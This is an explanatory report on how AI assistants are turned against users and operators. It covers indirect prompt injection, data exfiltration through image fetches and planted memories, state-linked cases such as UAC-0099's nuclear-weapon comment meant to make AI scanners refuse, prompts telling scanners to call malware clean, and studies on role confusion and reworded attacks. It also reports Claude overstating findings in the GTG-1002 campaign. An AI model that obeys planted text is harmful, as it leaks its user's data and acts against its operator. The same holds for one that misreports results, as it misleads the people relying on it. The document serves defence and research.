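# AI assistants turned against their users and operators: state-linked attacks, disclosure and defence

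## What it means for an AI assistant to carry an attack

An AI assistant is software that uses a language model to answer a person's questions or act for that person. Examples include chatbots such as ChatGPT, office copilots such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, and coding assistants such as Claude Code. Many assistants now search mailboxes, open web pages, edit files and send messages using their user's access. That access attracts intruders. A stranger who cannot open a company's mailbox can still send an email to it, and the assistant that reads the email may be able to open everything else in the mailbox.

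The user gives the assistant its tasks, and the operator is the organisation or person that deploys it and sets its permissions. In a firm that runs Copilot, the employee is the user and the firm is the operator; someone who sets up an assistant at home is both. Some of the intruders are state-linked groups, meaning that investigators connect them to a government with a stated degree of confidence. The degree of confidence matters because investigators infer the connection from evidence and can be wrong.

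### The parts of an assistant

The model at the centre of an AI assistant produces text using only the text in its context: the system instructions that the developer or operator wrote, the user's request, and any files, web pages and tool results that the surrounding software has added. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) divides the context into instructions, which should steer the model, and data, which should only inform it. The paper traces the whole family of attacks to the lack of an enforced boundary between the two.

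A model acts by producing a tool call, which is a request for other software to open a page, run a command or send a message. The model never runs anything on its own, as Anthropic explains in *How tool use works*. The developer's code, or for some tools Anthropic's servers, carries out the request and adds the result to the conversation. The model then continues, often with another call. Because ordinary software carries out each request, an operator can add a check between the request and the action.

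An agent is an assistant that carries out a task in several steps by calling tools. The term has no settled definition, as the Frontier Model Forum noted in its *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026). The forum's working description covers any system that uses external tools to carry out a goal-directed task on a user's behalf. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, also requires the system to plan and keep track of its state from one turn to the next. Many agents get their tools from MCP servers, programs that offer tools or data to an assistant through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol.

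Users connect their accounts to give an assistant's tools access to their data. ChatGPT can search a connected Google Drive or Slack and, with some apps, create or change things there. OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* lists approval settings that range from asking every time to allowing all actions, the last only for eligible apps or accounts. These settings control when ChatGPT asks first, but what the app can reach depends on the access the user granted when connecting it and on any workspace controls. Connections are also getting broader. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT connects two Google accounts, write access included* (2026) reports that since 28 August 2026 a user can bring a personal and a work Google account into the same conversation, with permissions on Gmail and Calendar that go well beyond reading.

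People tend to overlook an assistant's memory. Copilot can save facts and preferences from a conversation, which Microsoft then includes in the context for later answers. The feature is still in preview but on by default. A saved memory stays until the user deletes it, even if the user deletes the chat that produced it, so a sentence saved once can reappear in many later conversations. Microsoft records no memory actions in the audit log of Purview, its compliance product, so an administrator who checks that log won't see that the sentence was saved.

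### One request from start to finish

Suppose a clerk at a wholesaler types "summarise today's email". The table follows the request through a typical agent.

| Step | What happens | Does outside text enter? | Can the assistant act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Set-up | The software loads system instructions, tool descriptions and saved memories | Yes, if an outsider wrote a tool description or planted a memory | No |
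| 2. Request | The clerk types the request | Only if the clerk pastes or attaches someone else's text | No |
| 3. First tool call | The model requests today's messages and the software fetches them | No | Yes: it reads the mailbox with the clerk's access |
| 4. Result | The messages go into the context | Yes: anyone who knows the address can write here | No |
| 5. Further calls | The model may request an attachment, a linked page or an older thread | Yes, with every file or page | Yes: it opens files, contacts outside servers and, where it has permission, sends or deletes mail |
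| 6. Answer | The application displays the summary | No | Yes, if the display loads an image or other file from an outside address |
| 7. Afterwards | The assistant may save a memory | No | Yes: it changes what later conversations start from |

On an ordinary day the clerk learns only that a delivery is late and that Thursday's meeting has moved. Products differ in when they gather outside text. Copilot first gathers relevant work data, a step Microsoft calls grounding, and then passes the enlarged prompt to the model, so outside text can be in the context before the model produces a word.

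Most of the danger comes in at step 4. An email reaches the model as a set of labelled fields, which Choi and colleagues sort by who controls them. The mail service generates the sender's address and the message's identifier, while whoever wrote the email controls the subject and the body. The sender label helps less than it seems to, because the model does not parse the format as strictly as ordinary software would. In their demonstrations, text in the body of one email could pass for a second email from a trusted sender.

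Indirect prompt injection means placing instructions in content that an assistant will read, so that it follows the attacker instead of the user. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes a hypothetical case in which a spam message contains instructions for an email assistant to gather the private contents of the inbox and forward them to the attacker. Moving data out of the victim's control in this way is called exfiltration. The user in this example does not need to click on anything in the spam. Security researchers call an attack zero-click when it needs no action by the victim beyond normal use of the product, such as asking for a summary. Sometimes the user does not even need to ask, because OpenAI lets eligible users set up tasks that start whenever a new Gmail message arrives, although such a task pauses if one of its actions requires approval.

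### Helper, target and channel

A report that a group "used AI" in an intrusion can mean three different things, illustrated here with invented cases. In the first, AI helps the attacker. An intruder has a chatbot write a fluent Danish email to a shipping firm in Esbjerg, hoping that someone there will give up a password. The firm may own no AI at all. In the second, AI is the target. An intruder breaks into a software company and copies the model that the company spent a year training. In the third, AI is the channel for the attack. An intruder sends a wholesaler's clerk an invoice with hidden text in it. When the clerk's AI assistant summarises the inbox, the hidden text causes it to forward the supplier contracts to the intruder.

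The defences differ accordingly. The shipping firm cannot switch off somebody else's chatbot and has to rely on its usual protection against phishing. The wholesaler chose its assistant, set the permissions and can change them. Researchers also treat these problems separately. Chu's survey of attacks on agents leaves out human misuse of AI, such as writing malware or automating phishing, because a separate literature covers it.

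In borderline cases, an assistant counts as a channel for the attack if its access let the intruder reach something they could not have reached otherwise. For example, malware that got onto an engineer's laptop without the assistant's help might then start the victim's coding assistant and instruct it to look for passwords. If the malware could have read the same files by itself, the assistant was only a helper. The assistant was a channel if it was logged in to a code repository that the malware could not otherwise open, and the attack reached the repository through it.

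### The confused deputy

Computer security had a version of this problem long before language models. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates source code, had permission to write in its own directory so that it could keep a file of usage statistics. Users could also name a file for the compiler's debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

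The compiler was intact, but it drew authority from two sources, its own permission and that of the user who ran it, and had no way to specify which one it was using for a given file. Hardy wrote that it "serves two masters". Tymshare first added a way for a program to switch between its two authorities, but soon found that some programs needed more than two. Hardy preferred to use a capability, a token that both identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. A user who wanted debugging output would have to hand over a token for the destination, and no ordinary user would have held one for the billing file.

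An assistant that acts with its user's rights is in the same position as the compiler. Microsoft explains that Copilot can open only what the signed-in user may open. This limit stops an employee from reading a colleague's files through Copilot, but it does not protect the employee from the sender of a malicious email, because a request prompted by the email carries the employee's own rights and passes the same check. Checking each action separately does not help much either, since reading a contract and sending a message are both permitted. According to Chu, a distinguishing feature of attacks on agents is that the harm comes from combining authorised actions.

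David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that developers can repair a classical confused deputy such as Hardy's compiler, but that language models are "inherently confusable" because they have no internal distinction between data and instructions. Training and filtering can make confusion rarer. David C advises designers to plan for the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to every tool the assistant can call. That is a sound starting point for an operator, because it is easier to review a list of permissions than to predict a model's behaviour.

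### The lethal trifecta as a test

A shorter check comes from Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes widely on prompt injection, gave the name to a combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. Put as questions about an assistant, the test runs:

1. Can it reach private data?
2. Can text or images from someone untrusted get into its context?
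3. Can it pass information to the outside by any means?

If the answer to all three questions is yes, an attacker may be able to steal the data, and Willison advises removing one of the three conditions. The questions apply to everything the assistant can use in a session, taken together. A user who adds a harmless-looking tool to two others may therefore meet all three conditions without noticing. A single tool can also be enough. Researchers showed that GitHub's official MCP server could read public issues, which anyone can write, and could also open private code and publish the result.

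People tend to get the third question wrong. An assistant that cannot send email may still load an image from a web address, and the address can carry stolen text. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* (2026) documents such an attack, demonstrated against Microsoft 365 Copilot, which meets the first two conditions by design. The researcher shared a Word document containing hidden instructions, and the user typed only a greeting to Copilot. Copilot then found a private email and displayed a preview that fetched a font from the researcher's server, with the email's text in the address. The researcher tested a real product, and there was no real victim. The flaw went through coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports a flaw privately and publishes after a fix or an agreed period. Microsoft received the first report in October 2025 and completed the fix on 5 March 2026. The flaw's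 CVE, the public identifier for a single software vulnerability, is CVE-2026-24299.

The trifecta covers little besides data theft. A planted instruction can also do harm without any data leaving, for example by making an assistant delete a mailbox, approve a payment or break a production system. Willison (2025) acknowledged in *Prompt injection* that these other risks can be worse. Meta widened the third condition to cover any agent that can "change state or communicate externally", and the first to cover access to sensitive systems as well as private data. Its rule allows an agent working without supervision to meet at most two of the three conditions in a session.

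Willison welcomed the change but objected to Meta's diagram, which marked every pair of properties as safe. An agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do damage even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that an agent without access to sensitive systems could by definition change only things that do not matter much, such as files in an isolated test environment. Meta nevertheless replaced "safe" with "lower risk". Ayzenberg's reply holds only if the operator has correctly identified which systems are sensitive, so a useful fourth question about any assistant is what it could delete, alter or approve.

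Two more gaps concern time and likelihood. Memory lets an attack spread over several sessions, so the untrusted text can arrive on Monday and the private data on Friday. Embrace The Red demonstrated this on Copilot as well, with a planted memory that leaked passwords from later conversations. Microsoft fixed the flaw in December 2025. Three yes answers also show only that an assistant is exposed, not how often an attack would work. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in a test that achieve the attacker's goal. In July 2026 the testing firm Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts, across 72 scenarios, on Claude Code in its auto mode, which vets actions automatically instead of asking the user to approve each one. None succeeded against the three Claude models tested. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, wanted more independent confirmation and doubted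 that any version of auto mode could stop a project's setup instructions from leading the assistant to a malicious package. A low success rate is a reason to worry less about the attacks in the test, but it doesn't change what the assistant is permitted to do.

### Four routes to a victim

Attackers can turn AI products against the people who use or pay for them by four routes.

- Hidden instructions: the attacker plants text in an email, document or web page, and the victim's assistant follows it.
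- Tampered tools: the attacker alters something that an assistant loads or runs, such as an MCP server, a software package or a hook (a command that a coding assistant runs automatically at a set event, such as the start of a session), and this has happened outside the laboratory, for Willison recounts how an unknown attacker published a version of the coding assistant Cline that also installed another agent, OpenClaw.
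- AI services used as relays: malware on a victim's machine passes its command and control traffic, by which the attacker directs it, through an AI service, where it can look like ordinary use.
- Stolen model access: the attacker takes over someone else's paid access to AI models and uses or resells it, a practice known as LLMjacking.

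## Judging what state-linked groups have been shown to do

State-linked groups use AI routinely, but a defender needs to know something narrower: whether they have turned a victim's own assistant against its owner. News coverage often blurs the two. A headline about Russian hackers and AI may rest on a chatbot's logs, on one comment in a script, or only on the language in which somebody wrote a settings file. Three questions help to sort such claims:

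1. Who saw it?
2. What artefact supports it?
3. How firmly do investigators tie the group to a state?

### Witnesses and artefacts

A model provider sees the prompts and the accounts that sent them, but it does not normally see what an attacker did with the answers. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes two cases from February 2026. Temp.HEX, a group based in China, used Google's model Gemini to compile details on people in Pakistan. Google saw no direct targeting as a result, but the group's campaign included similar people in Pakistan soon afterwards, so Google could only suspect a connection. Another group, UNC6418, used Gemini to look for particular email addresses and account credentials. Google then saw the group send phishing emails to all of those accounts, so it could connect the prompts to the attack.

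Other sources have different gaps in their evidence. A victim, or the investigators it hires, can read the victim's network logs but may never learn what the intruder typed into a chatbot. A security firm that obtains malware can show what the code contains, but this does not show that it worked. Governments may have intelligence that nobody else has, but they often publish their conclusions without it.

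Some artefacts are also stronger evidence of AI use than others. Malware that contains a prompt and sends it to a model leaves little doubt that the attacker used AI. The style of the code is weaker evidence, though it can still be persuasive. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) described a criminal script that exploited a previously unknown flaw in a system administration tool. Google had high confidence that an AI model helped to find and exploit the flaw. The script had textbook formatting, many explanatory notes and an invented severity score. Google did not think the model was Gemini, so it had no prompts of its own to check the inference against.

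A public database, *AI Hacking Incidents*, applies similar tests to reported attacks in which the attackers used AI. On 17 November 2026 it listed 289 attacks since January 2023. It grades 146 of them as "confirmed", meaning that the model provider, the victim, a government or the primary investigator states that AI played a part and has evidence such as provider logs, recovered prompts or malware that calls a model. Another 110 are graded "strong", meaning that a credible firm or agency infers AI use from artefacts. The other 33 are "suspected" because the evidence is thin, second-hand or an attacker's own boast.

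The grade "confirmed" applies only to the use of AI. A confirmed attack may have failed, and the attacker may be unknown. The confirmed attacks also include some in which nobody hijacked an assistant, such as the deepfake video call at the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong. In 197 of the 289 confirmed attacks, the AI only assisted a human. Two or more independent publishers reported only 57 of the attacks, a single publisher reported 201, and the maintainers know of the other 31 only through an incident database.

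The counts are not a sample of all attacks either. The database has 27 attacks for 2024, 80 for 2025 and 177 for 2026 up to mid-November. Some of this growth is probably real, but some may come from investigators looking harder for AI and journalists wanting to write about it. Security firms also publish selectively. The Slovak security company ESET (2026) says its report on state-aligned groups from April to September 2026 covers only part of what its paying customers receive.

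Some attacks leave less evidence to report. UNC6508, a group whose targets match Chinese strategic interests, has run an open model inside its victims' cloud accounts, according to Gizmodo's *Silicon Valley’s AI Agent Push Has Been Paying Off—for Cybercriminals*. This left no commercial provider with a record of the prompts. Nobody can use the 289 reports to work out what share of intrusions involves AI, or how likely a particular firm is to face one.

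### How firmly a group is tied to a state

Investigators use stronger and weaker terms to attribute attacks to states, and news reports often ignore the differences. Investigators who call a group "government-backed" are claiming that a government supports it. "China-nexus" and "Russia-aligned" are looser terms that can also cover contractors or a group whose relationship to the state is unclear. "Suspected" weakens any of these terms. Google gives provisional names such as UNC6508 to clusters of activity that its analysts have not merged into a known group, so the name alone does not indicate whether a state is involved.

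The label "Russian-speaking" is weak evidence of state involvement. In November 2026 Google reported what its analysts believe is the first attack that AI ran from start to finish. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, explains that the attribution rests on Russian-language comments in the code, including instructions in a settings file on where to enter access keys. Many criminals also write in Russian, and anyone can ask a model to write comments in it. Google named neither a group nor a state, so calling this a Russian state operation goes beyond what it reported. The evidence that the attack was automated is much stronger than the evidence about who was behind it.

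An attribution is easier to judge when split into two links, one from the artefact to the group and one from the group to the state. Malware that only one group uses can make the first link strong but leave the second uncertain.

### AI as the attackers' helper

Google reports roughly quarterly on how groups tied to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia use AI. Much of that use resembles ordinary office work. In May 2026 Google said that attackers most often use language models for research and troubleshooting, as everyone else does.

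APT42, an Iranian government-backed group, gave Gemini a target's biography and had it devise a persona or scenario that might get the target to reply. The North Korean group UNC2970, which poses as corporate recruiters, looked up job roles and salaries at defence and security companies. APT41, a group backed by China, pasted in the documentation of open-source tools and asked for explanations and examples. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* that a Russia-based group, UNC5792, experimented with AI models in bots that searched Telegram channels for material of interest to the Russian authorities.

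Attackers who rely on another company's chatbot can expose their operations to that company. The November 2025 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes how the Iranian group MuddyWater asked Gemini for help with a script that contained the address of the group's control server and its encryption key. Google used them to disrupt the campaign. The same edition describes an unusually clear artefact from a Russian case. APT28, which Google calls Russian government-backed, used malware against Ukraine that queries a hosted model for commands and then runs them.

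Some groups have gone further and used AI to look for software flaws. APT45, a North Korean group, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse published vulnerabilities and check code that exploits them. Google Threat Intelligence Group judged that the resulting collection of exploits would be impractical to manage without AI. A few months earlier, China's APT31 had posed as a security researcher and directed Gemini to analyse ways into specific US targets. A suspected China-linked group then used two agent tools, Hexstrike and Strix, against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. The tools could choose their next step and check for vulnerabilities with little human supervision. Google did not report what, if anything, the group obtained.

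Google's judgement of how serious the threat is has changed over the year. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group had not seen state groups achieve "breakthrough capabilities" that fundamentally alter the threat. By September, according to CyberInsider, Google had found a China-linked espionage group trying to build an agent that could examine a network and choose its own actions, but the group had not got beyond attempts. Google had not yet seen anyone run a fully autonomous system that discovers unknown flaws and exploits them against real targets.

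The case of the Russian-speaking attackers and their system, which Google named exploit_agent, followed two months later. The system compares widely used software before and after each security update, works out which flaw the update repaired, writes an exploit and runs it. Data on the attackers' server pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites as targets. This was a large step, but it does not quite overturn the September finding, since a flaw that a vendor has just fixed is no longer unknown. It does give organisations less time to install updates. Otto also reports that a China-nexus group was building an automated attack framework, probably for espionage, and that unnamed attackers had used open-source attack frameworks against a US aerospace organisation.

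Google has good evidence of what happens on Gemini but usually poorer evidence about its competitors' models. It also has a stake in what its reports conclude, because they partly describe the misuse of its own product and its success in stopping that misuse. This doesn't make the findings wrong, but it does make the series a better guide to what state groups try than to how often they succeed.

### GTG-1002 and its critics

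In the best-known state-linked case, Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that a group it calls GTG-1002 had used Claude Code for espionage. Anthropic attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations and got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a few important decisions.

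As the provider, Anthropic could see what Claude did, so its account is good evidence that the campaign happened and that Claude carried out much of it. Outsiders could check little of the rest. Security researchers complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, such as server addresses and file fingerprints, which would let other defenders look for the same intruders. Anthropic also did not publish the evidence behind the attribution.

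Critics also doubted the 80 to 90% figure, which depends on what counts as work. An agent can make thousands of scanning requests in the time a person takes to choose one target, but the choice of target may matter more. Anthropic acknowledged that Claude sometimes overstated its findings and claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, so the operators would have had to check its results.

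GTG-1002 is a helper case because the attackers ran the assistant themselves. A victim could not have kept them out by changing the permissions of its own copilot.

### UAC-0099 and the nuclear weapon comment

In August 2026 ESET reported that a state-linked group, UAC-0099, had written text for a defender's AI to read. The text was in a malicious script that the group used early in an attack on a target in Ukraine. The script's comments, which a computer ignores when it runs the code, included a request for help with making a nuclear weapon. ESET named the technique GuardBreaker.

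Security teams increasingly give suspicious files to a language model and ask what the code does. Training and filters make these models decline dangerous requests. The comment, a simple form of indirect prompt injection, was meant to trigger such a refusal so that the model would stop before it reached the malicious part of the file.

The script belonged to a campaign that CERT-UA, Ukraine's government computer emergency team, had documented in July. *UAC-0099 Is Now Hiding Malware Inside a Fake Notepad++ Plugin* (Paganini, 2026) describes the attack. A phishing email carries an image that links to a download containing a script disguised as a PDF. When the victim opens it, a harmless PDF appears while the script, in the background, fetches a working copy of the text editor Notepad++ with a malicious plugin. The plugin installs a loader, a program that brings in further malware, and a scheduled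 task restarts it every three minutes. ESET calls the loader MATCHBOIL, and CERT-UA calls the new version MATCHBOIL.V2.

The campaign included other defences against analysts. One component uses up the computer's memory and processor time if someone starts it the wrong way, as an automated testing system might. ESET also found that in other recent attacks the group checked whether common analysis programs were running. The nuclear weapon comment looks like another low-effort precaution.

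ESET found the comment and explained its purpose, but did not report that it had stopped any scanner from working. ESET took the comment as a sign that the group thought the target's defences might include an AI system. That is plausible, although adding a comment takes almost no effort, and an attacker could include one without knowing whether the target used AI at all. The case therefore shows an attempt against a real target, but not that the attempt affected any AI tool.

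Whether the attempt could work depends mostly on what happens after a refusal. The comment may be enough to get malware past a scanner that lets files through when the model gives no verdict. If a refusal instead sends the file to a person or another scanner, the comment has drawn attention to the file. ESET advises against giving any single model sole authority to declare code safe, and says missing output should trigger further checks.

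The UAC-0099 case also fits awkwardly into the division between helper, target and channel. The scanner holds no mailbox or contracts that the group wanted to reach. It would become a channel only if it failed to report malware and so let it onto a machine that it would otherwise have protected, and nobody has shown that this happened.

The attribution is fairly strong, but it doesn't identify a government agency that controls the group. MATCHBOIL links the script to UAC-0099, because ESET has seen no other group use MATCHBOIL. The link between UAC-0099 and Russia rests largely on its connection to Sandworm, a group that investigators connect to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. SecurityWeek reports that ESET has seen UAC-0099 make the initial intrusion and then hand suitable targets to Sandworm. In one case described in a talk summary from the security conference LABScon,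 attackers wiped data at a Ukrainian grain logistics company in 2025, and investigators found that UAC-0099 had first got in through a targeted phishing email.

ESET calls UAC-0099 "Russia-aligned", while Markovic (2026), in *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware*, goes further and opens with "Russian state hackers". UAC-0099 handed targets to a GRU-linked group, which is good evidence that it cooperates with the Russian state but does not establish whether its members are officers, contractors or something else. The group remains active, and Zorz (2026), in *What is MATCHBOIL?*, reports that its malware had reached a Ukrainian energy company by October.

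### Planted text outside the laboratory

Others had tried this before UAC-0099. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) described malware found in June 2025 that contained text telling AI models to ignore their previous instructions. The malware looked like an experiment, and the text failed against some of the models the researchers tried. By November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group had seen attackers use FRUITSHELL in real operations. FRUITSHELL is a publicly available remote-control program with built-in prompts aimed at AI security tools.

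Criminals tried almost the same trick two months before ESET's report. In June 2026 researchers found Python packages containing fake instructions for biological and nuclear weapons, again meant to make scanners refuse to analyse them. The Hacker News' *Russia-Aligned UAC-0099 Plants Nuclear Weapon Prompt in Malware to Disrupt AI Analysis* (2026) connects the packages to a series of attacks on the software supply chain, the shared packages and tools from which developers build their programs. The security firm Socket thought the text might work in "weak pipelines" that give a model the start of a file without marking it as untrusted. Investigators had linked earlier attacks in the series to a criminal group called TeamPCP, but somebody leaked the malware's source code in May, so other groups could have been using it since.

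ESET also recounts that, in the same broader campaign, the firm StepSecurity found a prompt telling any model that read the file to report the package as clean. Another malicious package repeated a stock phrase of agreeable chatbots tens of thousands of times, apparently to fill the model's context before it reached the harmful script. As with UAC-0099, finding such text in a malicious file proves that somebody tried to evade detection, but proving that the attempt worked would also require a scanner's record.

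All of these attempts aim to make a security tool report nothing or report something false. An assistant that can act is a more valuable target. TeamPCP's malware placed files in project folders where coding assistants would find them, and used malicious settings to get the assistants to run the group's scripts. Mandiant, Google's incident response unit, has investigated real intrusions by the group, so this case is much closer to turning an assistant against its user than a comment in a script is. According to CoinLab's *Google reports AI-tool tampering in attacks on crypto firms* (2026), Google has also described intrusions at cryptocurrency firms that involved fake recruiters and tampered Claude Code settings, which downloaded a backdoor once the attackers were inside.

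QUIETVAULT, malware that attackers have used in real operations, is a borderline case. It steals developers' access tokens, then uses AI tools already installed on the victim's computer to search for other secrets. If QUIETVAULT could have opened the files containing those secrets itself, the AI tools only helped with the search, and removing them would slow the malware down without protecting the files.

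Attackers have also used chatbots to fool people directly. From early December 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group saw them get ChatGPT, Gemini and other services to produce plausible instructions for fixing a common computer problem, with a malicious command as the solution. The attackers then shared the conversation through the service's public link and bought advertisements that led to it. Victims who ran the command installed software that steals passwords and other data. Google had not seen attackers abuse the sharing feature in this way before. The attackers exploited people's trust in the chatbots, but no assistant acted with the victim's access, so the useful defence is to teach people not to paste commands from a web page.

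Planted text on ordinary websites needs more careful sorting, because much of it may have nothing to do with theft. A hidden line in a blog telling AI assistants to answer in rhyme is a prank. A shop's hidden line telling them to recommend its kettles manipulates search results and may cheat customers, but it does not expose anyone's email. A line telling an assistant to find a password and put it into a web address is attempted theft. All three would count as prompt injections in a survey of hidden instructions, so a large total may be of little use to a defender. Defenders need to know how many of the instructions are meant to obtain data or cause harmful actions, and how many assistants obeyed.

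The reverse mistake is to treat a successful demonstration as an incident. Researchers have made Copilot leak data, which shows that an attack was possible on a real product before Microsoft fixed it. These demonstrations are not evidence that a state-linked group did the same to a victim.

### The cases compared

The grades below apply the definitions from *AI Hacking Incidents* to the evidence for each case and are not the database's own ratings. All the cases involve real attackers, but some of their attempts had no known effect.

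| Case | Role of AI | Evidence | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| APT42, APT31 and others using Gemini | Helper | Confirmed: the provider saw the prompts | Groups that Google ties to Iran and China |
| APT28's malware in Ukraine | Helper | Confirmed: the malware contains the prompts | Russian government-backed, according to Google |
| GTG-1002 | Helper | Confirmed by the provider, with few details that outsiders can check | Chinese state-sponsored, with high confidence, according to Anthropic |
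| exploit_agent | Helper | Confirmed: investigators found the system and victim data | Russian-speaking; Google names no state |
| UNC6508's open model in victims' clouds | Helper, running on stolen computing power | Confirmed by Google | In line with Chinese strategic interests |
| UAC-0099's comment | Attempt to silence a defender's tool | Confirmed text, no demonstrated effect | Russia-aligned; passes targets to GRU-linked Sandworm |
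| Python packages of June 2026 | Attempt to silence a defender's tool | Confirmed text, no demonstrated effect | Unclear; investigators linked earlier attacks to the criminal group TeamPCP |
| TeamPCP's files for coding assistants | Channel | Confirmed by Google | Criminal |
| QUIETVAULT | Borderline, probably helper | Confirmed: the malware uses the victim's AI tools | Google names no group |
| Shared chats with malicious commands | Bait for human readers | Confirmed by Google | Google names no group |

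## How hidden instructions take over an assistant

TeamPCP had to get files into a developer's project folder before a coding assistant would act on them. Indirect prompt injection often takes less access, because the attacker only has to put text where an assistant will read it. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the concept. Until then, researchers had mostly assumed that attackers would type the prompt themselves. The paper showed that a stranger could attack someone else's assistant remotely, and demonstrated this on Bing's chatbot, code-completion tools and the researchers' own test applications.

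### From planted text to tool call

Against the wholesaler's clerk who asks for a summary of today's email, the attack has five steps:

1. The attacker places the text, in this case by sending the clerk an email. A web page, a shared document or a public code repository would also do.
2. The assistant retrieves the text along with the genuine emails.
3. The text joins the context.
4. The model treats part of the email as a request.
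5. A tool call follows, with the clerk's access.

Greshake and colleagues found that instructions on a web page affected Bing's chatbot even when human readers could not see them. The planted text can also be short, since it may only need to make the assistant fetch longer instructions from elsewhere.

*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a realistic attacker as someone who doesn't know what the user will ask and can't see how the assistant responds. Such an attacker has to write text that might work across many tasks and products. Researchers also run tests with an "adaptive" attacker, who knows the defence and the user's task and can keep revising the text after watching it fail. *AttriGuard* uses an adaptive attacker as a stress test, but considers one with that much knowledge unlikely in practice.

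### The attack in notation

He and colleagues also give a formal version. Let *U* be the user's task and *M* the attacker's task. An agent alternates between actions *A*, such as tool calls, and observations *O*, which are the results. Before its third action, its context is

*H*₃ = (*U*, *A*₁, *O*₁, *A*₂, *O*₂)

and the model draws *A*₃ from a set of probabilities that depends on *H*₃. The attacker cannot change *U*, the system instructions or the model, but can write part of an observation. If the attacker's email is in the second result, *O*₂ becomes *O*₂′, the context becomes *H*₃′, and the model draws its next action from the probabilities for *H*₃′. The attack succeeds if the resulting actions accomplish *M*.

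The attack does not change the model, so an administrator who inspects the assistant's software afterwards will find nothing wrong. The altered observation also stays in the context and can influence every later step. *AgentDrift* (2026), a collection of hijacked agent runs, counts an attack as successful if the agent takes even one action that serves the attacker. By that measure, an attack can succeed even when the assistant gives the clerk a perfect summary.

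An operator's options depend on whether the attacker's task needs tools that the user's task doesn't. If a user wants a summary and the attacker wants a payment, the operator can block the attack by not giving the assistant a payment tool. That doesn't work if both tasks use the same tools. An assistant that summarises documents and publishes the summaries needs its publishing tool, and an attacker may only want to change what it publishes.

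### How a model decides who is speaking

A conventional program can keep its code separate from the data it processes, but a language model receives instructions and data together as one sequence of tokens (words and word fragments). Chat software adds role tags to show where each part of the sequence came from: the system instructions, the user, a tool, or the model's own reasoning or earlier answers. Developers train models to follow the user and to treat tool results as information. The tags would protect the assistant if the model relied on them.

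Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, put passages of ordinary web text inside each of five kinds of tag. They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the tag from the model's internal activity. Because the wording was the same under every tag, the probe could learn only from the tag's effect on that activity.

Next, the researchers took 200 real conversations and put the users' messages inside tool tags, which is roughly what happens when an assistant reads a web page that contains a command. A model that relied on the tags would have represented these messages as tool output, but the four open models tested relied largely on how the text sounded. The probe gave a probability of 76 to 88% that the text was a user's and no more than 20% that it was tool output.

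This confusion also predicted which attacks would work. Ye and colleagues had an agent summarise web pages that contained a command to upload a secret file. They kept the command the same and used 212 templates to vary the text around it. Over 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group where the probe scored the command lowest as user text, and 70% in the group where the command scored highest.

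Another experiment gives stronger evidence that style is a cause. The researchers added forged reasoning in the model's own style to harmful requests. When they rewrote the forgeries in a different style but kept the argument, the attack's success rate fell from 61% to 10%. Absurd arguments worked almost as often as plausible ones (60% versus 63%), so the models seem to have treated the forgery as a conclusion they had already reached, without evaluating the argument.

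The probe results cover models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, and larger commercial models may represent roles differently. Forged reasoning did work on the GPT-5 family, though less often than on the other models.

Ye and colleagues use these results to explain why models do well on standard tests but fail against a persistent human attacker. A model can ignore a planted command because it recognises that the command came from a tool, or because the command resembles attacks it saw in training. Recognising the source would work no matter how the attacker phrased the command. The researchers conclude that current models mostly rely on resemblance, which leaves them exposed to attacks that look unfamiliar.

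### The same request as routine procedure

If models rely on resemblance, rewording an attack should be enough to make it work again. Rahman and Kim (2026), in *The Framing Gap*, gave an agent a fake secret, told it to send the secret only to one trusted server, and asked it to summarise a web page. The tools recorded what the agent tried to do without carrying it out. An attack counted as successful only if the agent kept the secret when it read a clean page and gave it away when it read one with planted instructions.

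The researchers first tried ten kinds of openly worded attack. They then tried eight related pages, seven of which presented the same leak as a routine technical step or made the attacker's server look like the trusted one.

| Model | Openly worded attacks that succeeded | Attacks in the reworded family that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 40% |
| GPT-4o mini | 10% | 62.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 10% | 62.5% |
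| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 19.5% | 62.5% |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 22% | 86.2% |
| Mistral (7B) | 26% | 27.5% |

GPT-4o refused every openly worded attack in 200 trials, but two of the reworded pages worked every time. Mistral was the exception, and Rahman and Kim do not claim to know why. Five paraphrases of one effective page had success rates on GPT-4o ranging from 0 to 100%, and Rahman and Kim calculate that an attacker who tried three of them would succeed about 96% of the time. Thirteen pages written from scratch all failed, in 130 trials, so attackers have good reason to copy a page that already works.

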